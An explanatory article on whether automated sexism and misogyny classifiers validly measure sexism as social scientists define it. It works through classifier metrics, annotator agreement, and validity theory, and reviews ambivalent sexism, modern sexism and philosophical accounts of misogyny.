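# Construct validity of sexism and misogyny classifiers: what automated detectors measure and what social science means by sexism

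## How a text classifier measures something, and what makes the measurement valid

A sexism classifier is a computer program that labels text as sexist or not sexist. Platforms can use such programs to find posts that may need removing, and researchers use them to estimate how common sexism is in collections too large for anyone to read. For most classifiers, people label some texts by hand, and a statistical model learns from these examples to label new ones the same way. A researcher who reports that 5% of the posts on a forum are sexist because a classifier flagged 5% of them is using the classifier as a measuring instrument, as a psychologist uses a questionnaire.

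The sentence "Women should be cherished and protected by men" comes from the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, a questionnaire that the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske published in 1996. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) uses it as an example of benevolent sexism, meaning beliefs that seem kind to the holder but cast women as weak, pure or in need of men's protection. The sentence contains no insult, threat or swear word, so a filter for toxic language would very probably let it through. In *Critical Perspectives* (2023), Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins ran comparable remarks through Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. A comment telling a colleague "You look too beautiful to do this job" scored 23.5% for toxicity, and "Boys are better at math than girls" scored 24.6%. Both come from a group of sentences that the researchers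 chose because they scored under 50%, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how often it occurs. Toxicity scores were also a poor guide to misogyny in the hand-coded tweets of *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022), especially where the misogyny was implicit.

Jigsaw built Perspective to find rude comments that drive people out of a discussion, so it can miss a polite sexist remark and still do that job. But if someone trains a classifier on texts labelled "sexist" and treats its output as a measurement of sexism, the validity of that measurement depends on whether the output tracks sexism as psychologists understand it or something closer to rudeness about women.

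### From a definition to a test score

Sexism is what social scientists call a construct, an abstract property that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. Anyone who builds a sexism classifier has to choose an operationalisation of the construct, meaning a definition, a set of labels and a procedure that together make sexism countable. *Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020) documents each step of that work, so it is a convenient example.

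The researchers first defined sexism in a codebook, the written rules for labelling texts, which they based on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism. They then reused older collections of tweets and gathered 3,826 more, dated 2008 to 2019, by searching Twitter for the phrase "call me sexist, but". Paid online workers labelled a sample of these texts. Five people read each text, and it counted as sexist if at least three of them labelled it sexist.

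The next step is training. In the simplest of their models, a logistic regression, every word has a weight. The model adds up the weights of the words in a text, each multiplied by a number that is larger for words frequent in that text and rare elsewhere. If the sum is z, the model's probability that the text is sexist is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training finds the weights that bring these probabilities closest to the human labels. On one set of tweets, the weights were 3.83 for "sexist", 2.94 for "girl" and −1.28 for "love". The model receives only words and labels, not a definition of sexism, so any word that helps separate texts labeled sexist from the rest gets a large weight, whatever the reason. BERT, a neural network that Google had already trained on a large body of text, also uses word order and context, but its training on the sexism labels still aims to match those labels.

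Finally, the researchers compared each model's output with the human labels on the 30% of texts they had kept out of training, and repeated the training and testing with five different random splits. Holding texts back guards against mistaking memorisation for accuracy, but against little else, because the held-out texts usually come from the same collection and are labelled by the same annotators under the same codebook. If the codebook leaves out benevolent sexism, the test labels do too, so missing it doesn't lower a model's score.

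### Scoring a classifier against its labels

Suppose a test set has 100 texts and annotators labelled 24 of them sexist. A classifier flags 20 texts, including 15 that the annotators labelled sexist.

| | Annotators: sexist | Annotators: not sexist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: sexist | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Classifier: not sexist | 9 | 71 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are sexist, here 15/20 = 0.75. Recall is the share of sexist texts that the classifier flagged, here 15/24 = 0.625. In practice, "sexist" in both definitions means "labelled sexist by the annotators". The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.68 here, and it stays low if either of them is low. The same calculations for the "not sexist" class give a precision of 71/80, a recall of 71/76 and an F1 of 0.91. Macro-F1 is the plain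 average of the two F1 scores, (0.68 + 0.91)/2, or about 0.80.

Accuracy, the share of all texts on which classifier and annotators agree, is easier to explain than macro-F1 and is 86% in this example. But a program that always answers "not sexist" would be 76% accurate on the same data without detecting any sexist texts. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, would be only 0.43. For the "not sexist" class, its precision is 0.76 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.86. For the "sexist" class, its recall is 0, so researchers set the F1 at 0. Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023), in *ValiTex*, cite a rule of thumb that an F1 above 0.8 is good and one below 0.5 is poor, but they add that the right cut-off depends heavily on what the classifier is supposed to detect.

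Researchers also check whether the annotators agree with one another. Raw percentages can overstate their consistency, because two people who both answer "not sexist" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of texts on which two annotators agree, and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ). A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose each annotator marks 24 of the 100 texts as sexist, but only 16 of these are the same texts. They agree on those 16 and on the 68 that neither marked, so pₒ = 0.84. Chance alone would give pₑ = 0.24 × 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.635. Kappa is therefore 0.205/0.365, or 0.56.

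Krippendorff's alpha is defined as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and reassigned at random. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works with any number of annotators and with texts that some of them skipped. In the example, Dₒ is 0.16. The pool holds 200 labels, 48 of them "sexist", so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 48 × 152/(200 × 199) = 0.367. Alpha is 1 − 0.16/0.367, again about 0.56. Birkenmaier and colleagues cite a rule of thumb under which any value below 0.67 is poor.

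Samory and colleagues report kappas of 0.62 for sexist content and 0.82 for sexist phrasing, but these values are not directly comparable with a Cohen's kappa from another dataset. They are Randolph's kappas, which assume that annotators guessing at random would use every label equally often. With two labels, this makes pₑ 0.5, and the same 100 texts have a Randolph's kappa of 0.68 but a Cohen's kappa of 0.56.

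### Construct validity

Perfect agreement between annotators (a kappa of 1) and perfect classifier performance on their labels (a macro-F1 of 1) would not establish that the labels measure sexism. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out an approach in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that much later work builds on. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is claimed to capture. Some tests can be checked against an undisputed criterion. For example, an employer can check whether a puzzle identifies good workers by comparing puzzle scores with later job performance. Construct validation is needed when no available criterion or fixed list of contents adequately defines the quality being measured.

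In one of their examples, a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a certain drawing are showing "compulsive rigidity", and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. But the psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so it is arbitrary to call one a test and the other a criterion. Annotators' labels are like the psychiatrist's ratings. They are a second measurement of sexism and also need validating, although machine-learning researchers often call them "ground truth".

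Theory takes the place of the missing criterion. Cronbach and Meehl describe a "nomological network", a set of stated relations that tie the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. Each relation that holds up when tested with the instrument's scores gives some support to the claim that the instrument measures the construct. People can use this evidence to agree on what an instrument measures only if they accept roughly the same theory. If one psychologist means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Similarly, a user who means open contempt by "sexism" and one who includes protective condescension can reach opposite conclusions about the same classifier without either making a mistake.

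They also allow for an instrument to become more accurate than the judgments first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. Later they trusted thermometers over touch because the readings gave steady melting points and regular relations with gas pressure. A classifier might likewise become a better measure of sexism than the labels it was trained on. Showing this would require evidence comparable to the melting points, which a score on held-out labels does not provide because it only measures agreement with more labels of the same kind.

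Forty years later Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, grouped the ways a measurement can go wrong into two kinds and held that both are present in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that the measurement leaves out part of the construct, as when a classifier catches slurs but misses condescension. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct affects the scores. Messick's examples include a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants, and test questions with stray clues that let people answer correctly without the ability being tested.

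A classifier can score well by relying on clues other than sexism itself. Samory and colleagues tried a crude rule that calls a text sexist if it contains any word from a list of gendered words such as "mother" or "waitress". On older Twitter datasets with their original labels, the rule reached a macro-F1 of 0.73 because the sexist and non-sexist tweets were about different topics. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) expresses the problem as D = G(C, Z), where the text D results from the construct C and everything else, Z, such as topic, style and author. If C and Z are correlated in the training texts, a model can use Z in place of C. If they are also correlated in the test texts, the score will not fall.

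Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to machine learning. They argue that many harms that researchers had blamed on biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation. For instance, some American health-care programs tried to identify the patients with the greatest needs by predicting who would cost the most. Black patients with the same needs had lower past costs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, even though the model may have predicted costs well. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and stress that it is always a matter of degree. The questions in the table apply these aspects to a sexism classifier.

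| Aspect of validity | Question for a sexism classifier |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the texts with the highest scores look sexist to an informed reader? |
| Content | Do the definition, texts and labels cover every part of sexism, the kindly forms as well as the hostile ones, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with another measure of sexism that researchers have already validated? |
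| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from scores for rudeness, or from a count of gendered words? |
| Predictive | Do the scores go with things that theory links to sexism and that played no part in building the classifier, such as women leaving a forum? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out what researchers already have good reason to believe about sexism? |
| Consequential | What happens to people, and to the common idea of sexism, when someone acts on the scores? |

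The term "predictive validity" is misleading here because machine-learning researchers use "prediction" for guessing the labels of held-out texts. Jacobs and Wallach point out that predictive validity instead concerns properties outside the operationalisation. They also warn that convergent validity can give a false sense of security. Two risk scores for reoffending will agree if both treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and two sexism classifiers trained on collections of abusive tweets could agree for a similar reason. Scholars dispute whether a score's validity should also depend on the consequences of its use.

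### Why a high score is closer to reliability

A measurement of sexism is reliable if the same text gets the same label from another annotator, or from the same program a month later, and valid if the label actually measures sexism. *How we do things with words* (2019), a guide to analysing text as social data, says that accuracy and F-scores are perhaps better signs of reliability than of validity when there is no objective truth to check against. A macro-F1 of 0.9 shows that the program labels texts much as another annotator from the same team would.

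A classifier's measured precision depends on which team labelled the texts. Samory and colleagues relabelled 678 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had published as sexist in 2016, and under the new codebook only 278 of them were sexist. A classifier that reproduced the 2016 labels perfectly would have a precision of 1 on these tweets by the old labels and 0.41 (278/678) by the new ones. This does not prove the new labels right, because they come from another operationalisation of sexism, one that is wider in some respects. Many of the tweets it excluded were abusive without being about anyone's sex. But since the classifier is the same in both cases, its precision cannot show which set of labels to believe.

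Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. The researchers knew whether each pair had exchanged contact details. The model's ratings correlated with the human ones at between 0.21 and 0.35, but both correlated with the exchange of contact details at only about 0.12. Both had taken negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, when in these conversations it weakly signalled attraction. This is a single study, and it tested prediction rather than labelling. Sexism labelling, however, has no comparable outcome that would reveal a shared error.

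Adding annotators does not remove an error that they all share. Jacobs and Wallach model a measurement of height as the true height plus an error, and the average of many measurements approaches the true height if the ruler is unbiased. For labels, one can add a term: label = sexism + b + ε, where ε is each annotator's individual error and b is the error they all share because they follow the same codebook. Averaging over more annotators reduces ε but does not change b.

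Cronbach and Meehl noted that high consistency among a test's items, which is one form of reliability, may lower the test's validity if the trait itself is varied. Something similar can happen with labels. A codebook that counted only slurs against women would probably produce excellent kappas, since people can spot a slur more easily than they can judge a compliment, but it would leave out much of what psychologists study. Very low reliability is also a problem, because scores that change from one reading to the next are hard to validate. Birkenmaier and colleagues refuse to use closed commercial services such as Perspective for scientific measurement partly because the owner can change the model at any time without anyone noticing.

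### The ValiText checklist

Their own proposal, called ValiTex in the 2023 paper and ValiText in later versions, turns validity theory into a checklist for text-based measures. The checklist covers three kinds of evidence. Substantive evidence is the reasoning, set out before any measuring, behind the definition, the choice of texts and the choice of method. Structural evidence comes from examining which words most affect the model's output, what the highest-scoring texts look like and where the model makes errors. External evidence comes from comparing the scores with independent information. Researchers should also rerun the analysis with different settings and data to see whether the results hold.

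The worked example in both versions is the sexism classifier of Samory and colleagues. It does well on substantive evidence because its codebook is drawn from psychological scales. The filled-in form, which the German social science institute GESIS hosts, reports 86% agreement when crowdworkers tried out the codebook on questionnaire items. That figure is the share of items (78 of 91) on which at least three of five workers chose the same category. On those 78 items, the workers' choice matched the researchers' own 63 times, or 81%. For structural evidence, the team examined the most predictive words and the kinds of message their best model misclassified. The external evidence, as Birkenmaier (2024) describes it in *ValiText*, rests primarily on comparison with human labels.

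Researchers disagree about whether that is enough. The political scientist Justin Grimmer and colleagues have argued that a close match with gold-standard labels might suffice. Birkenmaier and colleagues reply that gold-standard labels are hardly attainable for social science constructs, so researchers always need substantive and structural evidence as well. This second position seems better for a construct as contested as sexism. Yet Birkenmaier and colleagues' checklist marks comparison with human labels as recommended and comparison with any other outside criterion as optional. A research team can therefore complete every recommended step without checking its sexism scores against anything except people's readings of the same kind of text.

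## What social science means by sexism, and how its scales measure it

For much of the twentieth century psychologists thought of prejudice as dislike, and Gordon Allport's classic *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) calls it an antipathy. Prejudice against women fits that definition badly, because people of both sexes tend to describe women more favourably than men. *Beyond Prejudice as Simple Antipathy* (Glick, Fiske and colleagues, 2000) contrasts this "women are wonderful" effect with women's lower earnings and small share of the most powerful jobs. If prejudice is dislike, it is hard to see why a group that people like so much would have less money and power.

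In *Benevolent and hostile sexism in a shifting global context*, a review of the research, Barreto and Doyle note that people praise women mostly for warmth and men for competence, which brings status and power. The theory that now dominates the field treats some of the praise women receive as a form of sexism.

### Ambivalent sexism theory

In *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (1996), Glick and Fiske start from two conditions they consider common to human societies. Men hold more power than women, but they also depend on women for children, sex, affection and work in the home. Powerful groups tend to adopt beliefs that justify their power, so men's power produces hostile sexism, the view of women as rivals who try to control men through feminism or sex. Men's dependence on women produces benevolent sexism, the view of women as pure and precious but too weak to manage without a man's protection.

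Both forms cover the same three domains: paternalism (who is in charge), gender differentiation (how the sexes differ) and heterosexuality (sex and romance). The table gives the belief for each of the six cells, with a questionnaire item that roughly matches it. The placement of the hostile items is approximate because the questionnaire does not sort them by domain.

| Domain | Hostile sexism | Benevolent sexism |
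|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | Men should keep control over women. "Women seek power by getting control over men." | Men should protect and provide for women. "A good woman should be set on a pedestal by her man." |
| Gender differentiation | Men are the more capable sex. "Women exaggerate problems they have at work." | Women have special virtues that suit them to traditional roles. "Many women have a quality of purity that few men possess." |
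| Heterosexuality | Women use sex and relationships to manipulate men. Once a man commits, a woman usually puts him "on a tight leash". | A man is incomplete without a woman's love. "Every man ought to have a woman he adores." |

Glick and Fiske call the combination ambivalent, but people who hold both sets of beliefs need not feel conflicted, because they can apply them to different women. In earlier research by Glick, such people were hostile to career women and fond of homemakers. Glick and colleagues compare hostile sexism to a punishment for women who challenge men's authority, and benevolent sexism to a reward of protection and affection for women who keep to conventional roles. They expect the reward to be more effective, since people resist open contempt more readily than kindness.

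Under ambivalent sexism theory, whether a belief is sexist depends on what it implies about women's status, not on the feeling that accompanies it. A man who thinks women should be rescued first in a disaster may be sincerely fond of women, but his belief still counts as benevolent sexism because it casts women as needing protection and men as their protectors.

### How the inventory is scored

The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory turns the theory into 22 statements, eleven hostile and eleven benevolent. EMERGE's *Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI)*, a page in a library of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, gives the full list and the scoring rules. Respondents rate each statement from 0 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), with no neutral option. For six statements, such as "In a disaster, women need not be rescued first", disagreement indicates sexism, so the researcher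 subtracts those answers from 5. Hostile and benevolent sexism get separate scores, each the average of its eleven items.

Researchers can also average all 22 items, but the result is hard to interpret. A respondent who scores 4 on hostile sexism and 1 on benevolent sexism averages 2.5, and so does one who scores 1 on hostile and 4 on benevolent, although the first resents women and the second wants to take care of them. *Stereotypical conceptions of women's roles in contemporary Kyrgyz society*, which used a 12-item short form, reports the overall average for description only and relies on the two separate scores.

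These scores describe people, whereas a text classifier labels sentences. Psychologists have mostly tested the average of a person's answers, and changing one answer from 0 to 5 moves the hostile score by 5/11, or less than half a point. Someone may write "Women are too easily offended" in a passing temper or quote it to make fun of it. A psychologist who has the person's other 21 answers has some chance of telling which, but a program that sees one post doesn't have those answers.

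Glick and Fiske also tested items for the hostile scale that flatly asserted women's inferiority, but left them out because American respondents strongly rejected them. This is reasonable for a questionnaire, since a statement that nearly everyone rejects does little to distinguish respondents. But it means the inventory has no item about women being less intelligent than men, which is a plainly sexist belief. The inventory samples sexist beliefs that were still common among Americans in the 1990s, so anyone who uses it as a complete definition of sexism will have to add the cruder beliefs.

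### What the validation studies found

Glick and colleagues collected answers from more than 15,000 men and women in 19 countries. Only the Dutch sample was close to representative, and in eleven countries every respondent was a student. The researchers dropped the six reversed items, which had translated poorly and which were reworded in some countries, so the results are based on eight hostile and eight benevolent items.

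They first tested whether the answers had the structure that the theory predicts. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which assumes that a few underlying attitudes, called factors, produce people's answers. They calculated how strongly the items should correlate under that assumption, compared this with the correlations in the data, and scored the match on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. In the American sample, a model with a single general sexism factor scored 0.76. A model with separate factors for hostile and benevolent sexism scored 0.90, and the theory's full model, which also splits benevolent sexism into its three domains, scored 0.95.

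The full theory fitted significantly better than every alternative in 16 of the 19 countries, all but Colombia, Cuba and Japan, but the margin varied a good deal. In South Korea one factor fitted as well as two (0.89 each), and in Botswana one factor scored 0.90 against 0.94 for the full theory. *Attitudes towards Trans Men and Women in Spain* found that one-factor and two-factor models both described its respondents' answers adequately. The hostile items have formed a single factor rather than splitting into domains. The theory's six cells are therefore closer to four in the data, one hostile and three benevolent.

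Reliability was more uneven. Psychologists usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items of a scale are related and is a different statistic from the Krippendorff's alpha used for annotators. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, the standardised version is α = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Across the 19 countries, alpha ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 for hostile sexism and from 0.53 to 0.84 for benevolent sexism. With eight items, an alpha of 0.89 implies an average correlation of about 0.50 between items, and an alpha of 0.53 implies about 0.12.

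Glick and colleagues largely accepted the low alphas, citing Cronbach and Meehl's point that a varied trait calls for a less consistent scale. That is a fair defence of the benevolent scale as a whole, but not of its three parts, each of which is supposed to measure one thing. The parts' alphas averaged between 0.54 and 0.61, partly because each part had only two or three items left. *Beliefs about Sexual Assault in India and Britain are Explained by Attitudes* reports an alpha for benevolent sexism of 0.86 in its British sample and 0.67 in its Indian one, and the three parts appeared only among the British respondents.

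The inventory also has problems within countries. According to Barreto and Doyle, the benevolent scale is a poor measure among Latino and African American respondents. They also say the inventory should not be used to compare heterosexual people with sexual minorities, because its items relate differently to the underlying attitudes in the two groups.

A person's score on the hostile sexism scale only partly predicts their score on the benevolent sexism scale, so a study that measures only one can miss the other. Within countries, the correlation between the two averaged 0.23 among men and 0.37 among women. In the United States it was 0.44 for both sexes, so one score accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.44² = 0.19). The correlation between national averages was much higher, at 0.89. Countries with a lot of hostile sexism almost always had a lot of benevolent sexism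 too, even though many individuals within them held one without the other.

The individual correlation was even weaker among people who scored high on hostile sexism (0.07, against 0.26 among low scorers). Glick and colleagues infer that many sexist people are mainly hostile or mainly benevolent rather than ambivalent. If they are right, an instrument that detects only hostility will miss many people who are sexist by the theory's definition, and researchers can't correct for this by assuming that the two forms occur together.

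The two scales also differ in what they predict. In 12 countries, respondents listed up to ten traits that they associated with women and rated how good or bad each trait was. With the other scale held constant, people high in hostile sexism listed worse traits and people high in benevolent sexism listed better ones. In Chile, for example, the correlation with the average rating was −0.23 for hostile sexism and 0.31 for benevolent sexism. All 24 correlations had the expected sign and 22 were statistically significant. Benevolent sexism therefore goes with a favourable view of women, and a measure based on negative opinions would tend to score people high in it as less sexist.

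Women rejected hostile sexism more than men did in all 19 countries. The gap was usually smaller for benevolent sexism, and women scored higher than men in Botswana, Cuba, Nigeria and South Africa. Across countries, men's average hostile sexism correlated at 0.92 with women's average benevolent sexism. Glick and colleagues suggest that women have more reason to want a protector where men are more hostile. The data fit this explanation, but a correlation across 19 countries can't establish it.

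The cross-national study also tests whether benevolent sexism is a form of sexism, because the theory predicts that it will be stronger where women are worse off. Men's hostile sexism correlated at −0.53 with a United Nations index of women's share of parliamentary seats, senior jobs and earned income, and men's benevolent sexism correlated with it at −0.43. For a second index, covering education, life expectancy and living standards, the correlations were −0.47 and −0.40 after controlling for each country's general level of development.

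This support is weaker than it looks, because the two figures for benevolent sexism were based on only 18 or 19 countries and fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The national averages for benevolent and hostile sexism were also so highly correlated that Glick and colleagues could not tell whether benevolent sexism had any link with inequality beyond the one it shares with hostile sexism.

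### Whether benevolent sexism does harm

Experiments give more direct evidence. *Insidious dangers of benevolent sexism* (Dardenne, Dumont and Bollier, 2007) reports four. In the basic set-up, women heard comments from a supposed recruiter, then took a problem-solving test that they believed was part of a hiring procedure. Those who heard benevolently sexist comments did worse than those who heard hostile sexist ones. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including that the women had noticed the sexism, that the atmosphere was less pleasant, and that the women were trying less hard.

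The third experiment tested whether the sexism or the unsolicited help lowered performance. Paternalistic comments tend to include an offer of help that nobody asked for, and that offer alone might shake a person's confidence. But performance also fell after comments that instead praised women's special qualities, so Dardenne and colleagues concluded that the sexism caused the drop.

In the fourth experiment, women exposed to benevolent sexism had more intrusive thoughts about whether they were competent, and these thoughts statistically accounted for the whole drop in performance. The evidence that the thoughts caused the drop is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself. The experimenters assigned the comments but not the thoughts, so something else could have affected both the thoughts and the scores.

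A plausible explanation is that an insult gives a woman someone to be angry with, while a kindly remark leaves her wondering whether it is true. *Be Too Kind to a Woman, She'll Feel Incompetent* (Dumont, Sarlet and Dardenne, 2010) found that benevolent comments shifted women's views of themselves, and their memories of their own past, towards incompetence, which fits this explanation. But the study divided 45 participants among benevolent, hostile and neutral comments, or about 15 for each if the groups were equal, and two of its three authors had worked on the original experiments. It adds some evidence, but a large independent replication would add much more.

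In *The Burden of Benevolent Sexism* (2005), the social psychologists Manuela Barreto and Naomi Ellemers studied how people judge the two forms. Participants answered a short questionnaire about people who held hostile or benevolent views of women. Participants were less likely to see the benevolent ones as sexist, liked them better, and felt less anger. The harm in this case is indirect, since people rarely challenge sexism they don't recognise. The finding is also a problem for any measure of sexism based on people's first impressions of a text, because people tend to overlook benevolent sexism at first.

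Barreto and Doyle's review collects evidence on benevolent sexism from other settings. At work, women who face it get plenty of praise but fewer promotions and pay rises. Observers who watch an interviewer treat a female candidate in a benevolently sexist way rate her as less competent. People high in benevolent sexism recommend lighter sentences for acquaintance rape. Hostile sexism produces a larger initial jump in cardiovascular activity, but the body takes longer to return to normal after benevolent sexism.

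The evidence that benevolent sexism does harm is mixed. Only hostile sexism predicts how likely men say they are to sexually harass women. Women who endorse benevolent sexism report greater satisfaction with life, apparently because they see society as fair. In one study that Barreto and Doyle cite, women who experienced protective paternalism had more self-doubt and lower wellbeing, while those who experienced praise for women's distinctive virtues had less self-doubt and higher self-esteem. By contrast, the same sort of praise lowered performance in Dardenne and colleagues' third experiment. Praise in everyday life may affect women differently from a recruiter's remark just before a test.

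Circumstances can also shape beliefs. Having more children predicts stronger benevolent sexism two years later, but stronger benevolent sexism does not predict having more children. Some people seem to adopt the belief to make sense of a traditional arrangement they already live in.

### Modern sexism and neosexism

By the 1990s few North Americans would tell a researcher that women were less able than men, yet many opposed policies meant to help women. Two other scales, both from 1995, address this problem, which ambivalent sexism theory mostly leaves aside. In *Sexism and Racism*, Janet Swim and colleagues drew on research on racial attitudes to separate old-fashioned sexism, which is open support for unequal treatment and the belief that women are less able, from modern sexism. Modern sexism has three strands, which are denial that discrimination against women continues, antagonism towards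 women's demands, and resentment of supposed special favours. A typical item reads "Discrimination against women is no longer a problem in the United States."

Swim and colleagues found that people with high modern sexism scores overestimated the percentage of women in male-dominated occupations. This is useful evidence because the estimates were not part of the scale and can be checked against employment statistics. The finding suggests that the scale measures a mistaken belief about how equal the labour market already is.

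Francine Tougas and colleagues in Canada called their version neosexism. They defined it as a conflict between egalitarian values and leftover negative feelings towards women, and their 11-item scale predicted men's opposition to affirmative action. The scale overlaps a good deal with the modern sexism scale, but it focuses more on resentment of efforts to improve women's position and less on denial that their position needs improving.

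Glick and colleagues object when other researchers group benevolent sexism with modern sexism and neosexism as "subtle" sexism. They argue that modern sexism and neosexism are still theories of antipathy, but of antipathy disguised as concern for equality. Benevolent sexism is open support for different roles for men and women, expressed in language closer to medieval chivalry than to modern politics. In support of this distinction, benevolent sexism scores correlate weakly or not at all with scores on the modern sexism scale once researchers control for hostile sexism. Hostile sexism is closer to the modern forms, and the inventory's item about women who seek "special favors" under the guise of equality would almost fit in Tougas's scale.

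Counting denial of discrimination as sexism is awkward because the denial is also a factual claim. How wrong it is depends on the country, the decade and the kind of discrimination. A person can believe it out of ignorance, or from a general dislike of government intervention unrelated to women. Researchers who use the scale treat agreement as a sign of an attitude, and it seems to be a fairly good one across many items and respondents. A single sentence denying a pay gap is much weaker evidence of its writer's attitude.

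### Sexism and misogyny as philosophers distinguish them

Psychologists ask what beliefs a person holds, whereas the philosopher Kate Manne, in *Down Girl* (2017), distinguishes sexism from misogyny, two words often treated as synonyms, by what each does to maintain a social order. In her account, a patriarchal society expects women to give men care, admiration and sex, among other things, and to leave certain kinds of power to men. Sexism is the set of ideas that justifies this arrangement by making it seem natural or inevitable. Misogyny enforces the arrangement by policing women and punishing those who break its rules.

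Manne defines misogyny by what women face. If women who enter politics meet threats and humiliation that men in the same position do not, their environment is misogynistic, whatever any particular attacker feels. She rejects what she calls the naive conception of misogyny, under which a misogynist is someone who hates all women, or nearly all, simply because they are women. Hardly anyone would meet that description, since even a violent man may love his mother. Misogyny in Manne's sense is also selective, dividing women into good and bad and targeting the bad ones. Glick found a similar division among people who were warm to homemakers and hostile to career women.

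In Manne's sense of the terms, a text can be sexist or misogynistic without being both. A calm claim that evolution has made women better at caring for children than at running companies is sexist, though it threatens and insults nobody. A stream of abuse sent to a woman who has just been elected is misogynistic even if it makes no general claim about women, and readers who don't know whom it was sent to and why might mistake it for ordinary rudeness.

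Her distinction does not correspond exactly to the psychologists' distinction between hostile and benevolent sexism. The hostile scale measures beliefs, such as that women seek power, which can both justify the order and motivate punishment. Benevolent sexism also justifies the order and helps enforce it, by presenting women's dependence as a privilege and by offering rewards. Readers who equate "misogyny" with hostile sexism and "sexism" with benevolent sexism will misread both literatures.

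In *Woman-Hating* (2018), the philosopher Louise Richardson-Self uses Manne's terms to argue that misogynistic speech is hate speech and sexist speech is not, although both help to keep women subordinate. In her view, hate speech requires hostility, and speech that merely rationalises women's position may contain none. The distinction can be useful even to those who reject her conclusion, because it gives a principled reason for a hate speech filter to let through polite sexism that a sexism detector should catch.

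### Disputes over the theories and their scales

Whether benevolent sexism should count as sexism is partly a dispute about the word. Those who reserve "sexism" for contempt or unfair treatment can accept every experiment described above and conclude that some kindly beliefs have unfortunate effects. They also have arguments that don't depend on the definition. Benevolent beliefs bring women some advantages. Barreto and Doyle mention that judges tend to give women shorter prison terms than men for the same crime, and attribute this to the idea that women are weaker. The cross-national link with inequality is statistically fragile, as noted above. Some of the items also do not obviously rank women below men. For example, a respondent who doubts that people are often truly happy without a partner of the other sex scores higher on benevolent sexism, because the item is reverse-scored, but this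 belief may show little more than romanticism.

The case for counting benevolent sexism as sexism seems stronger for some of its parts than for others. Protective paternalism presupposes that women can't look after themselves, and both the performance experiments and the wellbeing data suggest that it does harm. The evidence is mixed for the idea that women have special virtues. The heterosexual intimacy items are the hardest to defend as sexist when taken individually, and the experiments by Dardenne and colleagues support calling the other two parts sexist. It would be reasonable to include benevolent sexism in the construct, with more confidence about "women need protecting" than about "every man ought to have a woman he adores".

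Critics of the theory sometimes object that many women like benevolently sexist men. The usual explanation had been that women find the behaviour pleasant and overlook the harm. Pelin Gul and Tom Kupfer tested this explanation in five studies, published in 2019 as *Benevolent Sexism and Mate Preferences*. Women preferred men with benevolently sexist attitudes or behaviour to men without them, especially as partners, because they expected these men to protect them, provide for them and commit to them. The women also found these men patronising and undermining, so they were aware of the harm but judged that the benefits outweighed it.

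This finding counts against the idea that benevolent sexism succeeds only because women don't notice what is wrong with it. It doesn't show that the attitudes are harmless, and the women in the studies didn't think they were. Barreto and Doyle add that women endorse benevolent sexism more when they believe that men are hostile, and when they are more afraid of crime. Preferring protectors is a sensible response to danger, and Glick and Fiske's theory predicts it. But the finding does mean that women's approval of a remark can't be used as proof that the remark is not sexist.

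A more practical worry is the age of the items. In 2000 Glick and colleagues already thought that the benevolent statements sounded less contemporary than the hostile ones. Someone who rejects the idea of putting women on a pedestal may still assume that the women in the office will organise the leaving party, and will get a low score. Barreto and Doyle point out that the theory was built to describe relations between heterosexual men and women, at a time when fewer people questioned the gender binary and fewer same-sex couples were raising children. *The development of ambivalent sexism* proposes an expanded model that distinguishes among the targets of sexism and adds people who do not conform to gender norms. If people still hold the same beliefs but express them in new wording, a questionnaire from 1996 will underestimate those beliefs, and so will any classifier that learned to recognise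 them from its 22 items.

After the 2016 American presidential election, researchers studying how sexism affects voters used a variety of scales, which made their results hard to compare. In *Optimizing the Measurement of Sexism in Political Surveys* (2022), the political scientist Brian Schaffner evaluated these scales and concluded that a subset of the hostile sexism items measures sexism best in political surveys.

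That advice is good for someone who has room for only a handful of questions and wants to explain an election. But a belief can be part of sexism and still do little to explain a vote, so the advice does not show that sexism consists only of hostility. Benevolent sexism may matter more in a job interview or a marriage than in a polling booth. A researcher who uses the short hostile scale from political surveys to define sexism in general simplifies the measurement by leaving out benevolent sexism, the part that people already find hardest to see.

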